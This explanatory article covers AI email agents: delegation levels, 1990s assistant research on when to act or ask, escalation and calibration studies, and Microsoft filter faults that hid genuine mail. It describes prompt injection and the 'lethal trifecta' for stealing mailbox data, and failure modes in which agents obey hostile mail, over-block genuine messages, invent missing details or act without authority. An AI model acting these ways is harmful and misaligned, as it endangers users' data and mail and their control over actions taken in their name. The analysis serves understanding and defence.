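# Letting AI agents handle email: what goes wrong when they sort, answer and act

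## What mail agents do and how they can fail

A mail agent is software built on a language model that reads a person's incoming email and sorts, summarises, answers or acts on it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. The same model can condense a contract, draft an apology or pick a folder, depending on its input. Older mail filters followed rules that somebody had written, such as moving everything from one address into a folder, or scored how much a message resembled junk. A mail agent can apply a loose instruction, such as keeping anything from a child's school easy to see, to messages nobody foresaw. Its central task is triage, which means deciding which messages need attention, how soon, and from whom.

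Some mail agents are built into the mail program, as Microsoft 365 Copilot is in Outlook. Others connect to an account the user already has. *Best AI Email Assistants in 2026 (Tested)*, published by Inbox Zero, which makes one such add-on, describes rules that a user types in plain language, such as labeling invoices and forwarding them to the accountant, or drafting a polite no to cold pitches. The product also learns the user's writing style from sent mail, files attachments and unsubscribes from newsletters in bulk. This is sales copy, but it gives a fair idea of what these agents can do.

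The number of active agents in Microsoft 365 grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). The figure covers agents of every kind, and the company gives no separate number for mail. An agent counts as active if it ran even once within 28 days, so the figure is better evidence that people are trying agents than that they rely on them.

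### From a message to an action

When a message arrives, an ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, assembles one long text. It contains the product maker's standing instructions, the user's own rules, a list of tools with a short description of each, and the message itself, often with earlier messages from the same thread. The model receives this text and returns more text, which may include a tool call. A tool call names a tool, such as "label", "archive", "draft", "send" or "delete", and gives the details the tool needs, in a fixed format that the harness recognises. The harness carries out the call using the permissions the user granted when connecting the account, adds the outcome to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call.

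The model can act on the mailbox only through its tools, so those tools limit what can go wrong. A model without a send tool can write a harmful email, but the email will stay in the drafts folder.

The harness is also the natural place to add approval requests, which pause a single action, such as a deletion, until the user allows or refuses it. Escalation is the broader term for an agent handing a decision to the user instead of making it, and it includes cases with no fixed trigger, such as a message that fits two of the user's rules at once. A programmer can attach an approval request to every send call in a few lines of code. Escalation in doubtful cases is much harder to guarantee, because it usually depends on the model's output reflecting the doubt.

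A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and ten years of correspondence will not fit. The harness has to choose which messages to include and cut or condense the rest. During a long job, it may cut an instruction that the user gave at the start.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose a timber supplier emails a purchasing manager at a furniture company on Tuesday. He mentions, after several paragraphs about a trade fair, that the oak she ordered will come two weeks late, but that he can send ash on the original date if she confirms by noon on Thursday.

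Sorting is the least she can delegate. The agent puts what needs her attention at the top and archives the rest. Ideally, the supplier's message is the first thing she sees. But the agent might label it "newsletters" because of its paragraphs about the trade fair and move it out of the inbox. Nothing on her screen would show that a message is missing. The supplier may wonder on Thursday afternoon, after the offer has lapsed, why she hasn't replied.

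When the agent summarises her email, she reads a digest instead of the messages. A summary such as "oak delivery two weeks late" would be true but nearly useless, because it leaves out the choice and the deadline. She could catch the omission by opening the original message, but she asked for a digest to avoid doing that.

When drafting, the agent writes a reply and leaves it for her to send. If the draft mistakenly accepts the delay, whether she catches it depends on how closely she reads. For its 2026 report, Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI, and 86% said they treat its output as a starting point and stay responsible for the thinking. These are self-reports about AI output in general, so they don't show how closely people read their thirtieth email draft of the morning.

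Acting is the furthest step. The agent sends the acceptance, moves the delivery date in her calendar and archives the thread. The supplier is the first person to read the reply, and her company is committed before she knows there was a decision to make. She can restore the archived thread, but she can't take back an email that the supplier has already read and acted on. The companies behind the personal assistants of 2026, including Muse, dots and Claude Duet, each had to decide which of these steps should wait for the user.

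Each level on this list gives the agent more power over the mailbox, but its mistakes do not become steadily harder to notice. Drafting delegates more of the work than sorting, but the user sees every draft before anything happens. A message wrongly archived during sorting can stay unseen for months. The levels also overlap in practice, because a sorter that archives messages is already acting on the mailbox.

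### Why people hand over their mail

Estimates of how much mail a professional receives differ by a factor of three or more. Microsoft's 2025 analysis of activity in its own office software put the average at 117 emails a day, most of which people skim in under a minute. The data run to February 2025 and leave out customers in education and in the European Union. A French study by the Observatoire de l'infobésité et de la collaboration numérique, which studies information overload, analysed 29,819 people's mailboxes over 2025 and put the figure at 169 messages a week, or about 34 per working day. That was 6% more than the year before.

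The French number needs some care. It reached the public through the magazine Next, and Le Fil IA's *L’IA générative, pompier-pyromane de l’infobésité au travail* (2026) is an AI-written summary of Next's report. The observatory is an offshoot of Mailoop, a company that sells ways to measure and prevent overload, and Next found the method poorly explained. The same people sent only 38 messages a week, slightly fewer than the year before, to 95 recipients. Distribution lists aside, much of what they received must therefore have come from outside the group.

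Some email is now written by machines. John Voorhees is managing editor of MacStories, a site about Apple products and apps, and companies that want coverage write to him all the time. In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, Voorhees (2026) recalls that he had never been good at keeping up with email, but that nothing had prepared him for this year's "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches". He responded by using agents to manage his email. He gives no count of the pitches, and the editor of an app site receives far more of them than most people do. But the same problem can affect anyone who gets email. With a language model, writing a plausible personal letter takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as much as before, so the recipient looks for a machine to do the reading. According to Le Fil IA, Suzy Canivenc, who wrote the research overview in the French report, calls generative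 AI a pyromaniac firefighter because it condenses text very fast and also produces it in bulk.

The best evidence on whether delegating email to AI saves time comes from a randomised experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise threads, flag messages that needed an answer and write drafts on request. The researchers used activity logs from Microsoft's programs to compare how the two groups' habits changed within each firm over six months.

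Before the experiment, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. In the May 2025 version of the paper, workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group. That average includes the tenth of licence holders who never used Copilot. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimate rises to 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate is in effect the 1.3 hours divided by the extra share of regular users that the random assignment produced (the two figures imply about 36 percentage points). It credits the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. A November 2025 revision gives a better figure, a saving of two hours a week for workers who used the tool.

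The estimate of two hours saved a week depends on how email time is measured. An early report on the experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), with some 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found a saving of only half an hour a week, but it counted the time people spent reading email. The later analysis counts the length of sessions, which continue until the worker has opened no message for fifteen minutes. Copilot users also handled their mail in fewer sittings, so part of the saving may be idle gaps that disappeared. Fewer sittings still helped them by leaving longer stretches of undisturbed work.

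Dillon and colleagues also found that regular users replied to about as many threads as before, roughly fourteen a week, and about as quickly. The researchers could not judge the quality of the replies because they had no access to the content of anyone's mail. A wrong answer that took two minutes less to write would therefore count as a gain in this study. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though random assignment does a lot to protect the result from bias.

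Fortune (2026) reported a much less favorable figure from ActivTrak, a company that sells workplace analytics. ActivTrak compared 10,584 people over the 180 days before and after they took up AI tools and found that their time on email rose by 104%. These people were not randomly assigned to use AI, and someone may well take it up just when their workload jumps, so the figure is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. It also need not contradict the Copilot experiment. The typical participant there had only one close colleague with the tool, so very few people were yet receiving AI-assisted mail from their own team. Voorhees plainly was receiving AI-assisted mail in 2026, though from strangers.

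### How a message can turn into an order

The supplier in the example asks an honest question, but a mail agent gives dishonest senders a new way to get what they want. They can use prompt injection, which is text in a message or document that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs part of what a visitor typed into a web form as though the site's programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text purely as data. Language models have no equivalent protection. The harness joins the user's rules and the stranger's message into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments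 a model processes, and the model continues that sequence.

Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give more weight to the user's part. But the marks are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a statistical tendency with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Training a model to disregard every request in a message wouldn't help either, because ordinary mail consists largely of requests. The purchasing manager's agent must pick up "Please confirm by Thursday noon", for example, and use it as information about what the supplier wants without taking orders from him. The difference depends on who is speaking and what the user would want, and punctuation marks can't settle that.

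Willison points out that a model's output varies from one run to the next, so a defence that worked in testing may fail on the same message later. He is just as suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, and simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and sending twenty emails is free. Real attempts are not independent, however, so a good filter may stop all twenty or miss all twenty.

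The damage depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator wrote), and a way to send data out. An agent that can read and send a user's email has all three from the start. The mailbox holds years of private correspondence and the password-reset messages that open the user's other accounts, and anyone who knows the address can send the agent text to read.

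An AI agent can be tricked into leaking data if it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send data out. With most AI products, somebody has to combine these three capabilities by connecting one tool to another. A mail agent that is allowed to send has all three from the start, and removing any of them takes away much of what the user wanted. An agent that cannot read strangers' mail is little use for triage. Removing the send tool is more practical, but it may not be enough, since Willison notes that almost any contact with an outside server can carry data away. He lists seventeen reports of such attacks on AI products between April 2023 and June 2025, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left, but the products still tended to follow instructions in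 the content they read.

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it understates what can happen to a mailbox. An attacker who wants to destroy mail needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete messages. The agent doesn't also need a way to send data out.

### Four kinds of failure

Mail agents fail in four main ways, and only one of them needs an attacker.

- An agent obeys a hostile message when it treats a stranger's text as an instruction and sends, reveals or deletes something on the stranger's behalf.
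- An agent hides a genuine message when it files away or rejects something the user would have wanted to see, which is over-blocking; the writer Cal Newport tried an AI sorter called Cora and, in Newport, in *Why Can’t AI Empty My Inbox?*, reports a far smaller inbox and some wrongly filtered messages, which he could find in a daily briefing and which were never urgent.
- An agent answers wrongly when its reply misstates a fact, misses the question or commits the user to something, as a draft accepting the late oak would.
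- An agent acts without authority when it does something to the mailbox, or in the user's name, that the user had not allowed or had expressly forbidden, even though no outsider asked for it.

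## When to act, ask or stay silent: three email assistants of the 1990s

For every message, an agent that can act on a mailbox must decide whether to act, ask the user or do nothing. If it asks too rarely, it sends and deletes things against the user's wishes, but if it asks all the time, it saves the user little work. Three research programs of the 1990s offered the first worked-out answers for email: Maxims, from the MIT Media Lab, and LookOut and Priorities, from Microsoft Research. None contained a language model. They used senders, wording and past behaviour to predict what the user wanted, with formulas simple enough to check by hand.

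### A score and two thresholds

Pattie Maes, who led the MIT work, set out two problems in her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture slides on the article, describes them as competence (how the agent learns when and how to help) and trust (how the user comes to feel comfortable delegating). Users could already write their own sorting rules, but they had to notice when a rule would be useful and update it as their habits changed, so Maes wanted the agent to learn by watching them instead.

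*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how this worked. Whenever the user acted on a message, the program stored the action and details of the situation, such as the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had already replied. When a new message arrived, the program found the few most similar stored situations, giving more weight to features that had predicted this user's actions well in the past. If she had nearly always chosen a folder by sender, the sender's name counted most. Each of these situations added to the score of the action she had taken in it, with closer matches adding more. The program predicted the action with the highest score.

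The program also computed a confidence between 0 and 1, which was high when the closest matches had the same action and were much more similar to the new message than any match with a different action. The user set two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report she could read later. She could set both thresholds separately for each type of action, for example to require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

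A confidence score of 0.8 didn't mean that the agent would be right eight times out of ten. Maes and Kozierok therefore showed users a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, so that users could set the thresholds where errors became less frequent. This works for everyday filing but less well for a rare, serious mistake, because the graph may not contain one yet.

Researchers had mostly tested the 1993 prototypes on simulated users. By 1995, according to MIT News, Maxims worked with Eudora, a popular mail program, on Macintoshes and PCs. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, tested the Eudora agent on three days of real mail from two graduate students, about 100 messages each. With the tell-me threshold at a very low 0.1, a new agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently had something to suggest. It made several mistakes at the start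 and several more near the end, when the student's habits changed. An agent that could consult the other student's more experienced agent made confident, accurate predictions from the first message. But two students in the same research group are likely to handle their mail alike, so this was an easy test of sharing advice between agents.

Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, found a gap in the design. Suppose a user files everything from David under "David" and everything about the hockey pool under "Hockey", and then David writes about the hockey pool. In their worked example, the two folders score 2.272 and 2.201. With the distances behind those scores, Maes and Kozierok's formula gives a confidence of about 0.04, below even the threshold of 0.1. Maxims would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice the unfiled message. But the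 agent has already narrowed the choice to two folders, and the user could pick one with a single click. Low confidence could mean either that nothing in memory resembled the message or that similar messages had been filed in two different folders, and a question is much more useful in the second case.

Fleming and Cohen proposed that the agent ask when the leading options score nearly the same, unless the question falls below a "bother" threshold that the user sets. The calculation also includes how important the action is and how often the agent has interrupted lately. Questions below the threshold go into a "question box" in the corner of the screen, which the user can open at any time.

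### The price of a wrong guess

LookOut helped only with appointments. When the user opened a message in Outlook, the program estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. Researchers initially trained the version described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud. If she didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

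Eric Horvitz's main addition was a way to derive the thresholds. He assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, then picked the option with the highest expected value. The best option is to act when the user is very likely to want the action, and to do nothing when that is unlikely. In between, asking is often best, because an unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. Users who disliked the default values could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

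A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b the benefit if she does, c the cost if she doesn't, and q the cost of asking her. Measured against doing nothing, the three options have these expected values:

- Staying silent is worth 0.
- Acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c.
- Asking is worth pb − q, because she approves the action only if she wants it, but spends q on answering either way.

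Asking therefore beats silence when p > q/b. It beats acting when the expected cost of an unwanted action, (1 − p)c, is greater than q, or equivalently when p < 1 − q/c. This second condition doesn't depend on the benefit b, since she gets it whether or not the agent asks first. A larger benefit therefore lowers the probability above which asking beats silence, but not the probability above which acting beats asking.

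A single confidence threshold for the whole mailbox can't suit both filing and replying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a correct action saves the user 2 minutes and answering a question takes her half a minute. The agent should then stay silent whenever p, the probability that the action is correct, is below 0.25. If filing a message wrongly wastes 1 minute, the agent should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.5 and file without asking above 0.5. If sending a client the wrong reply wastes 200 minutes on apologies and repairs, the agent should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9975, and reply without asking only if it would be wrong less than once in 400 times.

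If answering a question took more than 40 seconds in the filing example, asking would never be the best choice, and the agent should file the message when p is above 1/3 and leave it alone when p is below 1/3. In the client reply example, asking remains worthwhile at some probabilities until answering takes nearly 2 minutes.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm. A wrong guess put an unwanted window on the screen, and the user still had to save any appointment the program proposed. LookOut could also reduce the harm by attempting less. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and let the user do the rest. A mail agent that leaves a draft instead of sending a reply limits the harm in the same way, provided that somebody reads the draft.

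### When an interruption is worth it

A question that takes half a minute to answer may be far more disruptive if it arrives in the middle of a difficult meeting. Priorities addressed this problem by choosing whether to alert the user to a new message immediately or let it wait until she next looked at her mail.

The program in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) first estimates the harm of a user seeing a message late. Each message belongs to an urgency class, and each class has a fixed rate at which delay harms the user. The program can't be sure of the class, so it averages the rates, weighted by the probability of each class, to get the message's expected criticality. It multiplies this by the time until she would look anyway to get the expected harm of leaving the message alone. It then estimates the harm of an interruption from what she is probably doing,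 using her calendar, the time of day, her keyboard and mouse activity, and even the sound in her office. It should alert her when the harm prevented by avoiding the delay is greater than the harm of interrupting her.

The timber supplier's email about the late oak might, again with invented numbers, have a 30% chance of being urgent, in which case each hour of delay wastes 2 minutes, and a 70% chance of being ordinary, in which case each hour wastes 0.1 minutes. Its expected criticality is then 0.67 minutes per hour of delay. If the purchasing manager will check her mail in three hours anyway, an alert now saves about 2 minutes. That justifies an interruption that wastes 1 minute while she is browsing the web, but not one that wastes 5 minutes while she is in a meeting. If she won't check her mail for another 15 hours, an alert saves about 10 minutes with the same estimate of urgency, so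 the program should interrupt the meeting.

Horvitz and colleagues also allowed for bundling messages. Three messages that don't each justify an interruption may justify one together, because their benefits add up while the user is disturbed only once.

The fixed rate of loss is the weakest part of this calculation. Ignoring the supplier's offer does little harm until noon on Thursday, when it expires. Horvitz and colleagues knew that losses can be uneven, and gave the example of a meeting, after which most options for acting on a message are gone. They used constant rates to keep the calculation manageable, but this makes it much less accurate for email with deadlines.

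LookOut waited several seconds before offering help with a long email, so that the user could finish reading it. Horvitz's group based this delay on how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar. They wanted more time with longer messages, up to a limit.

Many people at Microsoft tried Priorities, but mostly a version that sorted mail by expected criticality and could play sounds, open urgent messages or forward them to a pager. A separate prototype made the full comparison between a message's expected criticality and the cost of interrupting the user, using a hand-built model of the user's attention. Wide use is therefore little evidence of how well the program chose when to interrupt.

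### Are the probabilities right?

All of these calculations depend on p being calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines a confidence estimate as calibrated if, among all the predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. But if an agent gives every message a 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its estimates are perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding which messages to ask about.

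The evidence from the 1990s on this point is limited. For Priorities, one of the program's own designers scored by hand 200 messages received over three days. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those scores, which is impressive for ranking. But if the program had doubled every estimate, the correlation would still have been 0.9, and the user would have had far too many alerts.

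*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies how language models choose between acting and handing the decision to a person, and derives the same upper threshold, 1 − q/c. It tests eight models on records of real human decisions, including hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most runs it also received a hint stating how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases.

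A model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, and these thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's was above 100%, which means that on the fitted line it would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. In the illustrative mailbox, GPT-5-mini's threshold would be about right for filing but far too low for replying to clients. Llama's would be safer for the client, but it would lead the model to ask the user about every newsletter.

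DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the hint. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The measure is indirect, and some of the curves it relies on are jagged. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one condition on loans and 27 points too high in one on toxic comments. A mail agent could similarly escalate too many invoices and too few complaints while its overall figures look fine.

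Some of this can be fixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this information alone raised the share of correct choices from 62.0% to just 63.9%, and extended reasoning alone had no effect, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. With both, GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training on worked examples of how to weigh wrong answers against escalating worked best. Qwen then made the right choice almost every time, even on film data that wasn't in its training.

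But the trained model still depended on the hint for its accuracy figure. Without the hint, it made up a figure and calculated from that, so the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own reliability, and emails don't come with an estimate of how likely the agent is to handle them correctly. None of the tasks involved email, and stronger models have appeared since.

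A user would also struggle to check the agent's probabilities where they matter most. To be 95% confident that an agent sends the wrong reply less than once in 400 times, she would need to see about 1,200 correct replies in a row. The regular Copilot users that Dillon and colleagues studied replied to about fourteen threads a week. At that rate, the check would take more than a year and a half, and she'd have to start again if the company changed the model.

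### Asking a useful question

A good estimate of p doesn't guarantee a good question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) collects earlier findings on this. In one benchmark, ten language models all asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem got worse as the conversation went on. In another, agents given requests with missing or mistaken details tended to make up what was missing instead of asking. In email, that could mean inventing a delivery date or a price that nobody has agreed to. In a third, models asked poor questions even when they had detected the ambiguity.

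Part of the difficulty is that an agent can be uncertain about different things. The purchasing manager's agent may be confident about how to write a polite acceptance but unable to tell whether she would accept ash instead of oak. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model give two numbers, one for its confidence in the next action and another for how much the user's request leaves open. The second number should determine when the agent asks a question, because it can't find out which wood she prefers by rereading the supplier's email.

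In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) go further and calculate which question to ask. Their method has the model list what the user might want and assign a probability to each possibility. For each candidate question, the model simulates the likely answers, updates the probabilities after each one, and estimates how much better its best action would then be. It asks the question with the greatest expected improvement, but only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering. A question is worthless if every answer leads to the same action. "Shall I reply to the supplier?" may be close to worthless, while the answer to "Would you take ash, or wait for the oak?" determines what the reply says.

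Dong and colleagues tried this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included simple confidence thresholds, which the researchers had to adjust separately for each task and each penalty for asking. Not needing that adjustment is an advantage for a mail agent, whose tasks change from one message to the next. However, the researchers set the penalty for asking and the value of a correct answer in advance, and a mail agent isn't given either.

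The rule also assumes that the user answers correctly. Reviewers do miss errors, as happens when doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. Suppose our user absent-mindedly approves one in twenty of the client replies that she would have rejected on a careful reading. The upper threshold hardly moves, but the lower one rises from 0.25 to 0.875. Between 0.25 and 0.875, the agent should now stay silent and let her write the reply herself, because offering a doubtful reply for approval is too risky. An agent that asks constantly probably makes such mistakes more common, since people pay less attention to the fortieth question of the day than to the first.

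The time losses in the formula are guesses too. If the wrong reply to the client wastes 20 minutes rather than 200, the agent may act above a probability of 0.975. If it wastes 2,000, the threshold is 0.99975. Few people could say which figure fits their own clients, and the formula leaves out the client's time, though some of the damage falls on the client. Maes anticipated a version of this problem in a 1995 WIRED interview that Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* She predicted that people would question who is responsible for an agent's actions, such as buying something the user didn't want.

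Finally, the rule assumes that nobody is tampering with p. Priorities looked for phrases such as "as soon as possible" and "deadline is" when it estimated urgency, so any sender could try to raise the estimate by including them. In 1999, a sender who succeeded gained only an undeserved alert. With a mail agent that can send and delete, a hostile sender has much more to gain by raising p, and the model bases its estimate partly on the sender's own message. Raising the threshold from 0.9975 to 0.9999 gives little protection if the sender can influence p. Asking the user to approve every outgoing email at least doesn't depend on p.

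## Genuine mail hidden by automatic filters: Exchange Online and AI sorting

Asking the user to approve every outgoing email doesn't help with incoming messages that she never sees. Most office workers have their incoming mail filtered without having chosen it. Their employer's mail service checks each message on arrival and moves suspected spam or phishing (messages that impersonate somebody to steal passwords or money) to the junk folder or to quarantine, a holding area outside the inbox. Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, does this, and the University of Cambridge warns its users that there is no way to turn the quarantine off.

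Several times in 2025 and 2026, faults in Microsoft's filters hid genuine mail at many organisations at once. Microsoft blamed faulty rules and machine-learning models, and no mail agent was involved. But Microsoft had to explain the faults to paying customers, so there is a fairly good record of who noticed the missing mail and how long the repairs took.

### Microsoft's faulty filters

Vumetric's *Microsoft: Exchange Online bug mistakenly quarantines user emails* (2025) reports that an Exchange Online bug was sending users' mail to quarantine in March 2025. The next fault began on 22 April and mostly hit emails with links to Adobe's website. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft said its machine-learning model had misclassified genuine messages as spam because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. The fault lasted 50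 hours. Microsoft's security software was also flagging harmless Adobe links as malicious, and as a side effect many of these links ended up at ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files. Users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak.

A day after that fault ended, Exchange Online began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft ended this on 1 May, after six days, by reverting to the previous version of its model. On 30 April, janakkhadka (2025), in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, asked on Microsoft's forum why Gmail messages kept being quarantined. Two days later, another participant complained that a lot of their company's internal email was being quarantined too.

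Hand-written rules can fail as badly as trained models. On 5 September 2025, an anti-spam service began flagging links that contained other links, according to BornCity's *Anti-spam service blocks links in Exchange Online and Teams* (2025). Such links are common in newsletters, where they count clicks. People couldn't open them in emails or in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and some messages went to quarantine. Microsoft's *MO1148487* adds that administrators could receive false alerts that someone had clicked a dangerous link. Microsoft's updates in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025) show that the company was dealing with lingering effects more than four days later.

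The longest of these faults began just after midnight UTC on 5 February 2026, when an updated rule for spotting phishing links started quarantining genuine messages. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates. The first update came 15 hours after the fault began and mentions information from customer support, so customers had probably noticed before Microsoft did. By the next morning, Microsoft had put the affected links on an allow list and expected new messages to get through, but that night customers reported that new messages were still being quarantined. On 9 February, a problem with unblocking the links delayed the release of quarantined mail. Microsoft could not confirm until 12 February that the fault had stopped catching messages.

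The repair took seven and a half days, based on the start and end times in Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026). In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a logic error in rules meant to catch new password-stealing campaigns, according to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a summary of an article from the news site BleepingComputer. The error affected thousands of harmless links, and further bugs delayed the return to the old rules. Microsoft had not disclosed how many users lost mail.

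Microsoft released the held messages, but one from 5 February could arrive a week late. By then, an offer with a two-day deadline like the timber supplier's would have expired.

### Who could see that mail was missing

In November 2026, another faulty update caused Outlook.com and Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail services, to refuse some genuine messages outright. Microsoft said the problem lasted from 6pm on 6 November to 11:02am on 9 November, about 65 hours (Heaton, 2026, *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*), though one email security firm logged its first refusals a day earlier. Microsoft blamed an update to its spam enforcement rules and rolled it back.

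Outside testers traced the refusals to a missing DMARC record, a short public entry that other mail services use to check a domain's mail. During the fault, the testing firm DMARKOFF sent a message from a domain without a DMARC record to 16 Outlook.com and Hotmail mailboxes, and all 16 refused it. After the firm added the most basic record, all 16 accepted it. Microsoft's published policy requires DMARC only from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, but the fault also blocked one-line replies from small offices.

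A refused message bounces, so the sender receives an error notice. The recipient sees nothing and, as Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out, won't find the message in a spam folder because it never arrived. If a message is quarantined instead, the sender gets no sign of trouble, but the recipient can still find it. Cambridge's system emails recipients a list of what was quarantined in the last 24 hours and deletes each quarantined message after 15 days. Somebody who ignores her mail during a three-week holiday could lose everything quarantined in the first few days.

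During the February fault, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* claimed that most of the people affected still didn't know. It's hard to see how anyone could have counted them, but the claim is plausible because people rarely notice that a message is missing if they weren't expecting it.

People noticed these faults because they were so large. When all Gmail messages are at risk, somebody will almost certainly be waiting for one of the missing ones, and administrators at different companies can share what they see. In February, Microsoft learned from new customer reports that its first repair had fallen short. A mail agent that wrongly archives one message every other day for one user doesn't produce such a pattern of reports.

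### How much genuine mail do language models hide?

A phishing filter estimates whether a message is dangerous. A mail agent also has to estimate whether a message matters to its user, and the same message may be vital to one person and junk to another. Few published tests measure how much genuine mail language models would hide, and most of those are about phishing.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compared how well a system called Jev and three language models (Gemini, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick) detect phishing. All four caught more than 92% of the phishing emails, but between 29% and 35% of the messages they flagged were genuine. Jev did best on every measure. Its scores imply that about half the test messages were phishing and that it flagged about 38% of the genuine ones.

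Phishing is much rarer in a normal inbox than in this test. If one message in fifty were phishing and Jev's error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the messages it flagged would be genuine. The share could be lower in practice, because the genuine messages in the test may have been more suspicious than ordinary mail. *JEV vs. LLMs* recommends such systems for triage and advises against automatic blocking without safeguards. But triage does little to protect genuine mail if flagged messages go to a folder that nobody opens.

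*PiMRef* (2025) found a similar weakness in ChatSpamDetector, a detector built on a language model, which flagged harmless mail too readily because it had to decide whether a sender was an impostor without enough information to check. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two older filters, rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the phishing. A newer filter may therefore catch more phishing but also hide more genuine mail. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that language models may flag genuine messages whose links lead to uncommon domains. A small firm writing to a customer for the first time is quite likely to include such a link.

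Only one of these tests, *Measure Before You Train* (2026), is about sorting a real person's inbox by type of message. It compared six systems on one multilingual inbox. In the first round, at least three of them mislabelled every one of the five client emails as an ordinary request or update. Who a sender is to the inbox's owner can be found in the record of whom she has written to before, not in the text of a single message. Automated notifications caused no trouble, although the researchers had expected them to.

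The same study looked at 118 emails that two language models had labelled as commercial offers or spam. Only 3 were really offers and 7 were spam. A user who let an agent archive everything in those two categories would have lost 108 other messages. The emails came from one person, and the human labels were open to dispute for 8–12% of them, so the exact figures won't carry over to other inboxes. None of these tests followed a commercial mail agent in daily use.

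### Strangers and the one-percent error

Some products specialise in filtering the mail where these errors are most likely. A cold-email blocker labels unrequested messages from people the recipient has never dealt with, usually sales pitches, or moves them out of the inbox. Inbox Zero's *Automate and clean your inbox* advertises this feature along with automatic labels for newsletters, marketing and urgent mail. It promises that users will "never miss an important email again" but gives no error rate.

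Automatic filters appeal to people who receive many AI-written pitches, but they can also hide a first email from a future client because it resembles a pitch. In both cases, the sender is unknown, praises the recipient's work and wants something.

A sorter can be right 99% of the time and still do real damage. Suppose a consultant receives 90 genuine messages a day, 85 from people she knows and 5 from strangers, and her agent hides 0.5% of the first group and 10% of the second.

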